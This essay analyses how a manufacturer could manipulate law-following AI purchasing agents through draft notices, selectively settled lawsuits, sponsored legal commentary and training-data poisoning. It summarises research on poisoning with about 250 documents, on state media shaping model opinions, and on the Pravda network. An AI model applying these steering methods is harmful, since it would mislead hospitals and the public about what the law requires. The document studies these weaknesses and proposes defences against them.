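Suppose the manufacturer sends the device regulator 40 reports of refurbished pumps that delivered the wrong dose, along with suggested text for a safety notice. The reports are accurate but omit how often new pumps fail. The regulator shortens the text and publishes it as a draft, open for comment for 60 days. The draft advises hospitals to consider avoiding pumps restored without original parts, which only the manufacturer sells. The first page states that the notice creates no legal obligations.

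A forecast-based rule should give the draft very little weight. Suppose the regulator finalises 80 per cent of its draft notices, and 5 per cent of final notices lead to a binding regulation. The chance that this draft will become law is then

0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

or 4 per cent. An agent that refuses purchases at 10 per cent would still buy the refurbished pumps. But it could easily estimate the wrong probability. If it asked how likely the regulator was to adopt the notice, it would get 80 per cent and refuse, even though the notice would not be binding after its adoption.

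The developer in the earlier example gave its status-based rule weights only for bills and acts, so it would have to add weights for notices. It might rank a regulator's advice above a newly filed bill because experts wrote the advice, and choose 0.3 for a draft notice and 0.5 for a final one. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent would keep buying refurbished pumps during the comment period and stop on the day the regulator finalised the notice. However much weight a court gave the regulator's opinion, the hospital's legal duties would be the same on both days unless the notice changed what the court would consider reasonable care.

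The agent should not ignore the notice either. Forty wrong doses are evidence of danger no matter who collected them. A careful agent would tell the hospital about the draft, look for the failure rate of new pumps, and ask the refurbisher for test results and the source of its parts. If the results were good, the agent could buy the pumps. If the refurbisher had none, the agent would have a reason to recommend another supplier, whatever the notice's status.

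The answer might also change if the advice came from a body that pays the hospital. A former official at the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, told Parrillo that healthcare providers search hard for the agency's latest guidance because they fear buying equipment and then being refused payment. If Medicare's guidance warned against refurbished pumps, an agent serving only the hospital's finances would hesitate to buy them. The manufacturer might therefore gain more by persuading Medicare than by persuading the device regulator.

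If many agents stopped buying refurbished pumps during the 60 days, the manufacturer could submit their purchasing records as a comment on the draft. The records would be genuine, and they would show the regulator that hospitals were already following its advice without difficulty.

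## Funding lawsuits to shift predictions of what courts will decide

A regulator's advice affects a hospital's legal duties mainly through the courts, which decide what counts as reasonable care. The pump manufacturer might therefore try to change what AI agents expect the courts to decide. It could do this without corrupting a judge, by paying for lawsuits likely to produce favorable rulings and arranging for unpromising ones to end before judgment.

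### Law as a prediction

A law-following AI needs a way to decide whether an action is legal when the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases, but they worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would decide. Courts already resolve disputes about what the law means, so this would tie the agent's judgment to a human authority. Lawfare's *Proceedings* likewise describe judgment prediction, or forecasting court decisions, as a crucial task for these agents.

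In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes famously defined the law as nothing more than prophecies of what the courts will do. He asked readers to imagine a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of jail. This man has no interest in legal theory, but he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes was describing what clients pay lawyers for, and he thought the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics".

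A familiar objection to the prediction theory of law is that a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict her own ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the theory may be wrong about what law is, but argue that acting on predictions of what courts will decide could still be sensible when the law is uncertain.

They also admit that it has practical limits. Many rules bind the executive branch of the US government but are unlikely ever to come before a court, so an agent working for a government department would have no ruling to predict. Rulings on infusion pumps could also become rarer. If agents stopped buying refurbished pumps because they expected courts to hold hospitals liable, fewer patients would be connected to one, and courts would have fewer chances to prove the agents wrong.

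### How accurately AI predicts judgments

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model could forecast ordinary lawsuits while they were pending. The researchers used 102,721 civil lawsuits begun between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts across 12 US states. Each time someone filed a document, the model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest.

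The model's forecasts were right 61 per cent of the time. Plaintiffs lost 44 per cent of the cases in the full sample, so always predicting a loss would have done noticeably worse. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 per cent chance, it was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Tort cases, which include negligence claims, were the most predictable, and disputes over business, property and intellectual property were among the least. An agent that relied on such a model would get good guidance in some cases and poor guidance in many others, though newer systems may do better.

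Higher scores elsewhere deserve some suspicion, because researchers often test models on documents that judges wrote after reaching their decisions. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. They gave their models short summaries of the facts, which another AI system had extracted from the judgments with instructions to leave out the result. The summaries still contained clues to who won, such as the phrase "respondents failed to".

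Watson and colleagues identified 200 three-word phrases of this kind, 4 per cent of those their simplest model used. A model trained on these phrases alone predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the same summaries. But when the researchers retrained the model without the phrases, its performance hardly fell, because it could use other information instead.

Lawfare reports that participants in the Cambridge workshop discussed research showing that judges often deliberately leave some of their reasoning out of their opinions. A model that learns only from opinions may therefore learn more about how judges justify decisions than about how they reach them.

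### Playing for rules

The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who bring or defend many similar cases. A person injured in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. The injured person needs to win this case, but the insurer can accept losing it if doing so helps in later cases.

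A repeat player can therefore treat a favourable rule as a gain in itself. Galanter expected repeat players to settle cases likely to produce unfavourable rules, and to fight or appeal those likely to produce favourable ones. Over time, precedents would come to favour repeat players, even if every judge ruled honestly. A litigant with many cases can also choose the most favourable court for each, drop the weak ones, and seek conflicting rulings in lower courts to encourage a higher court to step in.

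Galanter cites a study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. When a manufacturer cancelled a franchise, the dealer might have a great deal of money at stake, but the manufacturer rarely risked much in any one case. Manufacturers could afford to keep litigating until they got favourable interpretations of the Good Faith Act, the statute that protected dealers.

Galanter's figures on the US government are less clear-cut. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in about a tenth of the government's appealable defeats, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two thirds, so careful selection seems to have given the government only a small advantage.

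Galanter offered the theory as conjecture, and noted that few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is. Twenty-five years later, Lempert wrote in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. But according to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, from the same symposium, a large body of research confirmed the relative success of repeat players. Much of that research compared organisations with individuals, which differ in many ways besides how often they go to court.

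A company that funds other people's lawsuits can become a repeat player without being a party to any of them. Campaign groups also commonly fund this kind of test litigation, where the funder cares mainly about the rule a case may establish. A civil rights organisation looks for a sympathetic plaintiff and a promising court for much the same reasons as the pump manufacturer would.

### Which disputes reach judgment

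Court records would be a biased sample of disputes even if nobody tried to influence them. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes people take to trial are not typical. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the theory and four decades of evidence on it.

In Priest and Klein's model, a case goes to trial only if the two sides disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances to outweigh the savings from settling:

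P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

Here C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. If J is $1 million and a trial would cost the two sides $200,000 more than a settlement, their estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Differences that large mostly arise in close cases. Suppose each side slightly misjudges how careful the defendant was. If the case lies near the legal line, the plaintiff might put its chance of winning at 50 per cent while the defendant puts it at 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points, and the case would go to trial. If the defendant was clearly careful, the same errors might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, and the case would settle.

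Priest and Klein also predicted that, as the parties' forecasts became more accurate, plaintiffs would win close to half of the trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this, but strong support for the more basic claim that trials are not a random sample of disputes. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that did not. So doctors and hospitals tended to settle the cases they deserved to lose. Another study, of contingent-fee cases in New York City, found little or no selection.

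The theory also predicts that a side with more to lose from a bad ruling will win a larger share of the cases that go to trial. The evidence for this is weaker, and the better-informed side may win more often for other reasons. But if the prediction is right, AI agents could increase this advantage, because a ruling that changes thousands of agents' purchases is worth far more to the manufacturer than to any one hospital defending a claim.

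Klerman and Lee show that in many plausible settings win rates can reveal something about the underlying law despite selection, contrary to what Priest and Klein thought. An agent can still learn from a biased record if it has some idea of how the bias arose. Ordinary bias comes from many parties pursuing their own interests, and a forecaster can study it over time, but bias from a single funder may be confined to one narrow question with few earlier cases to compare.

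### Ten suits over refurbished pumps

Suppose ten patients in different states have each received a wrong dose from a refurbished pump. They sue their hospitals, arguing that buying refurbished pumps was negligent, and the manufacturer pays their lawyers. Each suit has an even chance of success. If all ten went to judgment, about five patients would win.

The lawyers identify four of the five losing cases in time. Those four patients accept small settlements from the hospitals, and the manufacturer adds enough money to make the offers attractive. The remaining six cases produce five wins and one loss. A naive predictor that counts only judgments calculates

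5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent, although the true figure is 50 per cent. An agent that refused to do anything a court would more likely than not find negligent would have kept buying refurbished pumps at 50 per cent. At 83 per cent it stops.

This tactic depends on knowing which cases will lose. Suppose half the cases would win in court, the lawyers' forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, and they settle every case they expect to lose. They keep four in five of the winning cases and one in five of the losing ones, so they win 80 per cent of the judgments. With even odds, the apparent win rate always equals the accuracy of the forecasts. Lawyers who were right 61 per cent of the time would raise it from 50 to only 61 per cent.

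Waiting for more information may not help much. Lera and colleagues found that, after accounting for a case's length, forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew. They also cite research showing that lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. But lawyers see things that never enter the record, such as a witness who performs badly in rehearsal.

An agent could protect itself by counting the settlements. All ten suits would appear in court records, even though only six produced a judgment. Even without knowing anything about the four that settled, the agent could work out that patients would have won between 50 and 90 per cent of the ten had all gone to judgment. If it also knew that one company had funded all ten suits, it would have reason to favour the lower end of that range.

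The effect depends on the predictor's design. For each new filing, Lera and colleagues' model looked up the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar earlier cases and recorded how often plaintiffs had won. This comparison was the strongest predictor in their data. For a new suit about refurbished pumps, the manufacturer's ten cases might be the ten most similar. A predictor would then count five wins in ten if it included settled cases in the total, but five in six if it used only published judgments.

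The manufacturer can also choose cases by their facts, looking for patients harmed by badly restored pumps. An agent might then apply the rulings to pumps that a careful refurbisher had restored and tested. A capable agent should notice the difference if it reads the opinions, which normally describe the facts, but an agent that works from summaries or win rates might miss it.

The hospitals' insurers would probably resist. They are also repeat players, and the malpractice study suggests that the defence already settles many of the strongest claims. An insurer that saw a dangerous precedent coming could offer a patient more than a jury was likely to award. The patient, not the funder, would normally decide whether to accept, so the manufacturer would either lose one of its five wins or have to pay the patient to keep going.

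Lawsuits also cost much more than press releases. In the invented figures used earlier, steering brings in $6 million before costs, so the manufacturer could spend up to $600,000 on each of the ten suits without losing money. It might recover some of that spending from the damages awarded to patients who win.

Part of the change would reflect a real change in the law. If a hospital appealed and lost, the appeal court's ruling would usually bind lower courts in that state, so an agent there that became more cautious would be following the law, regardless of how the case was funded. Trial court rulings generally do not bind other courts, so the five wins would change a naive forecast far more than they changed the law.

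### Models and missing cases

There is little direct evidence on whether skewed records mislead AI systems. Watson and colleagues showed that models exploit flaws in legal texts when they can, but their study examined leaked results, not missing cases. None of the prediction studies described here deleted one side's losses and measured how much the forecasts changed.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested for a related weakness by checking whether models pick a court's holding or decline to answer when the relevant legal authority is missing. Training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the right answers raised its rate of correct answers from 43.6 to 74.9 per cent and made it far less likely to abstain when it should have answered. But its rate of wrong picks also rose, from 21.8 to 38.1 per cent. A model like that might not readily detect that some of the cases it needed had never reached judgment.

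Researchers could test this fairly easily. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had 20 models or model set-ups decide cases as a court would, after reading arguments other models had written for each side. A similar experiment could give each model ten earlier rulings on refurbished pumps, then remove four of the losses and ask again. A third version could also mention that four other suits had settled. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether models correct for missing cases when told about them.

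### Collusive suits and vacated rulings

American courts already have some protection against manufactured precedents. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant had sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent controls allowed. The landlord argued that the controls were unconstitutional, and the trial court agreed. It then emerged that the tenant had sued under a false name at the landlord's request. The landlord's lawyer had found the tenant a lawyer, whom he never met, and the tenant learned from a newspaper how much money he was claiming.

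The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as collusive because the two sides were not real opponents, although nobody alleged that the facts put to the court were false. It added that even in a purely private dispute, a judgment cannot stand if one party controlled the suit by paying both sides' fees.

The manufacturer's ten suits would probably survive this test. The patients were really injured, the hospitals want to win, and the manufacturer pays only one side. The rule would apply if the manufacturer also secretly paid a hospital to put up a weak defence. The suits would not be shams either, since each has an even chance of success.

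Courts have also limited what a litigant can do after losing. An appeal court can vacate a lower court's judgment, which removes its legal force. Some losing parties used to pay their opponents to settle while an appeal was pending, then ask the court to vacate the ruling. *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership*, a page by Public Justice, an advocacy group that filed a brief against the practice, describes it as wealthy repeat litigants buying and destroying decisions.

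The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994) largely stopped losing parties in the federal courts from settling and then having the ruling against them vacated. A mortgage company had lost in the court of appeals in a bankruptcy dispute over an Idaho shopping mall. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the parties settled, and the company asked for the ruling to be vacated. The justices unanimously refused, reasoning that the company had chosen to give up its appeal and that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants". The Court also thought that easy vacatur might discourage early settlement, because litigants could wait for a ruling and have it vacated later if they lost.

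Exceptional circumstances can still justify vacatur, but an agreement between the parties does not qualify. In *ATSI Communications, Inc. v. Shaar Fund, Ltd* (Sack, 2008), a federal appeals court applied this rule even though the parties had made their whole settlement depend on vacatur.

These decisions stop a funder from erasing a bad ruling, but it can still prevent one by settling early. The manufacturer's four weak cases settle before there is any judgment to vacate. If the manufacturer misjudges a case and the patient loses, it can decline to pay for an appeal, which keeps the loss in a trial court. The Supreme Court could hardly forbid early settlement, because it saves courts and litigants a great deal of time and money.

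### The limit on predicting bribery

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an agent predicting what courts will decide should not conclude that an action is legal because it could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to pardon it. These acts might change the outcome of a case, but they don't affect whether the conduct was lawful.

They take their model from a practice called the *Erie* guess, named after a 1938 Supreme Court case. Federal courts sometimes have to apply state law, for example in a dispute between citizens of different states. If the state's own decisions leave the answer unclear, the federal court predicts how the state's highest court would rule. Basing that prediction on the fact that a particular state judge takes bribes would be plainly improper.

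It is unclear whether this limit covers lawful case selection, because most of the examples are crimes and settling a weak case is not. But persuading a president to grant a pardon need not be a crime either, so the limit seems to depend more on relevance than on legality. If so, it should also cover case selection, because whether four patients accepted settlements is irrelevant to whether buying a refurbished pump is negligent.

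The limit would do little to stop the manufacturer. It restricts the reasons an agent may give for expecting a ruling, but selecting cases distorts the evidence the agent uses to predict one. An agent that calculated an 83 per cent chance of a ruling from six honest judgments would not be relying on bribery or anything else it knew to be improper. O'Keefe and colleagues were also mainly concerned with an agent's own power to influence the courts, while here an outsider has influenced them.

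In an *Erie* guess, a federal court predicts how the state's highest court would rule, not how the trial judge likely to hear the case would. An agent that did the same would be less affected by the manufacturer's choice of friendly trial courts. It would still have to rely partly on lower court rulings, since the highest court might never have considered refurbished pumps. It would therefore also need to ask whether the available rulings are a fair sample, and how the highest court would rule if both sides argued the point fully.

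### One judge and many agents

Choice of court matters most when one ruling affects many agents. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about honest judges as well as pressured ones. If every law-following AI followed a single district judge's reading of a law, that judge's unusual legal philosophy or simple mistake would do far more harm than if other judges and lawyers could keep reading the law differently.

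They suggest that randomly drawn panels be the first to hear any dispute about the law governing these agents. They cite a precedent in election law, where Congress requires three-judge panels for certain cases because it is unusually important that the public accept the result.

Random selection would make choosing a court pointless. Suppose 30 per cent of district judges would accept the manufacturer's argument. A plaintiff who could pick the judge would be almost sure to win. With one judge drawn at random, the chance would be 30 per cent. With three judges deciding by majority, it would be

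3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

or about 22 per cent. A panel therefore protects against views that only a minority of judges hold. If most judges held the view, a panel would make the plaintiff more likely to win.

A funder that could drop cases would still have a way round the panels. It could file ten suits, see which judges each one drew, and settle those with unsympathetic panels. The chance of drawing at least one sympathetic panel in ten attempts is

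1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92 per cent. Courts could prevent this by sending every later suit on the same question to the first panel drawn, or by not letting a plaintiff withdraw once the judges' names were known.

The ten pump suits might never reach such a panel, because the proposal covers disputes about the law that governs law-following AIs. The suits are ordinary negligence claims against hospitals, and state trial judges would decide them one at a time.

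## Seeding legal commentary that AI systems read

Until courts have ruled on refurbished infusion pumps, an AI agent working out what negligence law requires will depend partly on commentary by lawyers and scholars. This commentary isn't binding, and anyone can add to it. The pump manufacturer could pay for articles arguing that a careful hospital buys new pumps, without needing the help of a legislator, a regulator or an injured patient.

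### Volume and authority

In 2025 two scholars of international law warned that states might do something similar. They focused on customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. There is no official list of these rules, so lawyers infer them from treaties, diplomatic statements, court decisions and the conduct of governments. Language models are trained on more of this material than any lawyer could read.

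The scholars questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about several possible rules. Both models answered the settled questions well, saying that custom forbids torture but not the death penalty. Their evidence was less reliable. ChatGPT claimed that ten countries of the Global South accepted a rule about when a state is responsible for groups it controls. When the scholars asked for sources, it cited one report for all ten. The report was about the equal treatment of LGBT people in Africa and contained no evidence of what any of the ten governments thought.

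The scholars suspected that a model's view of international law depends more on how much text supports a position than on who wrote it. Campaign groups and academics publish a great deal about human rights law, while governments, whose views form custom, often say little in public. If the scholars are right, states can gain by getting large amounts of text supporting their own views into training data. The scholars also expected many users to accept a model's answer as the law, which would make the effort more worthwhile. They had no data to prove this and offered it as a hypothesis for others to test.

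One remedy that has been considered is a model built only on United Nations documents. It would exclude blogs and campaign groups, but states could still influence it through the number and content of the documents they submit. A model trained only on law reviews would have the same weakness, because a sponsor could pay for more articles.

An agent working with national law has stronger sources to rely on, since a supreme court's ruling outweighs any number of articles. But commentary matters most on questions the courts haven't settled, such as whether a hospital is negligent if it buys refurbished pumps.

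Judges may consult the same models on such questions. In *Snell*, a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, note that Newsom listed the risk that lawyers, judges and would-be litigants would manipulate the models. They suspect that judges will turn to chatbots mainly in hard cases, where dictionaries and precedents have not helped. If a judge and a hospital's agent both used models that had absorbed the manufacturer's articles, the agent's mistaken forecast might come true.

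### Exxon's research on punitive damages

Companies were paying for helpful scholarship long before AI. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and Exxon later faced $2.5 billion in punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant more than to compensate victims. Exxon helped fund academic research on how predictable such awards are. Researchers gave many mock juries the same hypothetical case and compared the results.

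The US Supreme Court overturned the award in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). Justice David Souter's opinion criticised the "stark unpredictability" of punitive damages, but in a footnote he noted that Exxon had paid for part of the mock-jury research and wrote that "we decline to rely on it", as ABA Journal reports in *Souter’s ‘Great Mystery Footnote’ Disses Exxon-Funded Research*. The three-sentence footnote prompted considerable academic debate, including Epstein's article *Academic integrity and legal scholarship in the wake of Exxon Shipping*. In *The Exxon Valdez Decision* (2008), the law firm Horvitz & Levy reported the election law scholar Rick Hasen's view that the footnote was a warning about research funded by litigants.

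According to ABA Journal, some critics argued that Souter disclaimed the studies but adopted their approach anyway. If they were right, knowing who had paid for the research did not stop it from influencing the Court's decision.

An AI agent that retrieves articles could answer the question again without everything the manufacturer had paid for, then compare the two answers. A judge cannot do this, because a judge cannot forget a study after reading it. A model that learned from the articles in training has much the same problem. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training documents without making the model worse.

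The Court also knew about Exxon's funding. Scholars usually disclose funding in a note at the start or end of an article, but an AI agent may never retrieve that note. A law firm's newsletter may not mention that the firm represents the manufacturer.

Discounting funded research also risks undervaluing good evidence. The mock-jury studies may have been sound, and a company with a lot at stake may be the only one willing to pay for an expensive experiment. Similarly, an infusion pump manufacturer may know more than anyone else about how restored pumps fail.

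### Law firms that write for chatbots

Some lawyers already write web pages that they hope chatbots and AI search tools will use in their answers, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. They do it for the ordinary purpose of finding clients. In ABA Journal's *Move Over, SEO*, the marketing consultant Danny Decker advises firms to use their clients' questions as headlines and to answer each one straight away with a short summary. Decker says that nearly a dozen firms, mostly small, found clients or potential clients through AI searches in one month.

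Some evidence suggests that this style works. Cook's *AI as the New Front Door to Legal Services* reviewed the websites of 50 US law firms and searched Google for common legal questions that their pages answered. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, often passed over correct, detailed pages for ones that stated the same rule more briefly. It cited pages more often if they opened with a sentence or two answering the question. Cook runs a company that advises law firms on their online visibility, and the review looked for patterns without trying to measure them precisely, so it is suggestive at best.

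None of this is deceptive, and a clear answer is usually better for readers, but a preference for short, direct answers could favour one side of an unsettled legal question. Suppose someone asks whether a hospital is liable for using refurbished pumps. The manufacturer can answer "yes" in the first line of its page, while an honest writer has to explain that no court has decided, that the answer may depend on how the pump was restored, and that the law varies by state. If AI search tools are more likely to use the simpler page, the manufacturer gains an advantage without writing more than anyone else.

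Cook expects well-resourced firms to benefit most because they can afford to produce clear, well-attributed pages. Cook also worries that the public will see a narrower range of legal views. The firms' advantage depends on retrieval, so it could disappear quickly if Google changed how it chooses sources.

### Planted text in training data

A sponsor might hope for a more lasting effect by getting articles into models' training data. Researchers used to assume that this would require controlling a certain percentage of the data. For a large model, even a tiny percentage is a vast amount of text.

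In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. They planted documents in the training data designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

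Sixty articles about infusion pumps, or even 250, would not necessarily have a comparable effect on a model's legal opinions. The planted phrase had no ordinary meaning for the rest of the training data to reinforce, so the clean text did little to weaken what the model learned about it. The training data already includes other material about negligence, so the effect of articles about hospital negligence probably depends on their share of that material as well as their number. The manufacturer also wants the model to reach a conclusion in response to ordinary questions, which is harder than teaching it to react to one odd phrase.

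The planted behaviour may not last either. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They did not test whether planted behaviour survives realistic post-training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The research by Waight and colleagues is closer to the manufacturer's aim because it concerns opinions. They searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched news articles the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which was roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. A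 sponsor's text could similarly make up a negligible part of a model's training data but a large part of the data on one narrow question.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues gave an older open model, Llama 2, additional training on these articles. After training on 6,400 of them, the model's Chinese-language answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no.

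Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. When the researchers asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. On the website that accompanies the paper, Waight and colleagues report that the pattern becomes stronger in larger models. Across 37 countries that each have a largely distinct language, they also found that answers in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. The researchers acknowledge that each of these results could have other explanations.

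They think the influence so far has been unintentional, since governments were trying to persuade people and the models happened to read the results. But they see a growing incentive to influence models deliberately, and argue that companies and interest groups could use the same mechanism.

Whether China is an autocracy is a contested judgment, like whether a hospital took reasonable care. The study is therefore better evidence about legal opinion than the gibberish experiment is, though three differences would make the manufacturer's task harder. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before the researchers trained it on thousands of articles at once. The manufacturer, unlike China, can add its own views but cannot censor opposing ones. And 6,400 articles on hospitals' liability for refurbished pumps would stand out, since the existing literature might be a few dozen articles.

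Developers can remove planted text if they know where it comes from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of an open multilingual model filtered their data for Russian state propaganda, and cites a Latvian regulator that has restricted websites linked to Russian state media. The developers also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses one side of the debate. Blocking websites is less effective once others have copied the text. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents in the Chinese study came from a known government or news site. Blocking would be even less effective against sponsored legal commentary, which may appear in respected journals that developers want to train on.

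The balance of training data can also change without anyone planting material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined articles from state-owned and state-funded media in a widely used collection of English web pages. The share from outlets whose content the state controls, as opposed to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent increase came from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages for training. Similarly, if law reviews and textbook publishers keep AI developers out while companies' own papers remain free, sponsored commentary could become a larger share of the legal writing that models learn from, even if sponsors write no more than before.

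### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) puts their output at more than 3.6 million articles in a year. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, argued in February 2025 that the sites seemed intended for AI systems more than for human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its claims about the owners' intent and the tactic's effectiveness are hard to establish. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the people who coined the term, describes only a "potential intent".

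In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 34 per cent of the time, debunked them 48 per cent of the time, and gave no real answer 18 per cent of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025).

A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found the problem to be much less common. It asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. The audit criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that identified the claim as disinformation.

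Almost all the citations of Pravda sites came in response to very specific questions that reputable sources had not covered. The auditors attribute this to data voids, gaps in reliable information that leave a search tool with only poor sources to return. On this view, the remedy is to publish better information on neglected subjects. The auditors call their work preliminary, and it covers a handful of false claims on a single day in April 2025.

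The two explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot found a Pravda article, but not who put it there. Lawfare points out that disinformation can exploit such gaps, and someone who wanted to influence chatbots would benefit from looking for questions that nobody else had answered.

The legal position of hospitals that buy refurbished pumps is probably a data void. Few lawyers have reason to write about it, and most who do will have a client with an interest in the answer. Nobody can debunk an opinion about what a court would hold until a court decides, whereas reputable news organisations can debunk a false story about a secret laboratory. Chatbots are usually protected against the Pravda network because they find a reliable source contradicting it, but here there might be no such source.

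The audit also found that chatbots can make a bad source seem more credible even when they don't accept its claims. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim, about a third presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports". That might be enough for a sponsor of legal commentary, because a cautious purchasing manager at a hospital might choose new pumps if an agent said that lawyers disagreed about refurbished ones.

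Most of this evidence concerns retrieval. The four chatbots could search the web, and a link to a Pravda site suggests that the chatbot found the page while answering. When a chatbot repeated a false claim without citing anything, the claim might have come from training, a search or fabrication by the model, and the audit provides no way to determine which.

### Retrieved articles and repetition

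Li and colleagues tested retrieval on a question closer to law, namely which country a disputed territory belongs to. They asked 720 questions about 251 territories in the languages of the countries involved. Before answering, a model received articles from one claimant's state media, articles from all the claimants' state media, Wikipedia articles, or no articles.

When the models read one country's state media, their answers shifted towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which are mostly for foreign readers. When the models received articles from every claimant, their answers differed less between languages, but they agreed with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of accuracy, less than in any other condition.

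Wikipedia is a questionable standard for sovereignty, so a model that disagreed with it was not always wrong. The four models were also fairly old, and the researchers leave it to others to repeat the experiment with newer ones. Still, the results suggest that giving an agent both sides' commentary would make it harder for one sponsor to dictate the answer, without making the agent much more accurate.

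A model might handle sponsored commentary by giving more weight to better sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this with 13 open models. Each model was given two conflicting statements about an invented person, place or event, such as two dates of birth, with an invented source named for each. The models generally favored statements attributed to government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This counts against the simplest version of the two international lawyers' hypothesis, since the sources' authority did affect the models' answers.

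Repeating a social media user's statement overrode the models' preference for the government's. When the researchers showed the user's statement twice, all 13 models came to prefer it, even though the same user had made it both times. The effect was almost as large as when two different users made the statement. But when the researchers showed the statement once and attributed it to both users, the models still preferred the government's. The models responded to how many times the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people had made the statement.

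Telling the models that repetition should not affect their answers helped, but usually not enough. Additional training worked better. Training combined with a suitable prompt reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79 per cent, while keeping most of its original preference for stronger sources.

These results concern bare facts, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. A legal article gives reasons, which a capable model can assess. The best agents of late 2026 would probably notice two identical passages from one author, but they might find it harder to notice that one company had paid 60 authors to make the same argument in different words.

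### One sponsor and sixty articles

Suppose lawyers have written 100 articles on whether a hospital is negligent if it buys refurbished pumps, and the articles are evenly divided. A hospital's AI agent treats the share that answer "yes" as a rough guide to what a court would decide, and refuses to buy the pumps if that share is 60 per cent or more. The share is now 50 per cent, so the agent buys them.

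The manufacturer then pays for 60 more articles that answer "yes". The share becomes

(50 + 60) / (100 + 60) ≈ 0.69

or 69 per cent, and the agent stops buying refurbished pumps. If it counts the manufacturer once, however many articles it paid for, the share is

(50 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.50

and the purchase goes ahead.

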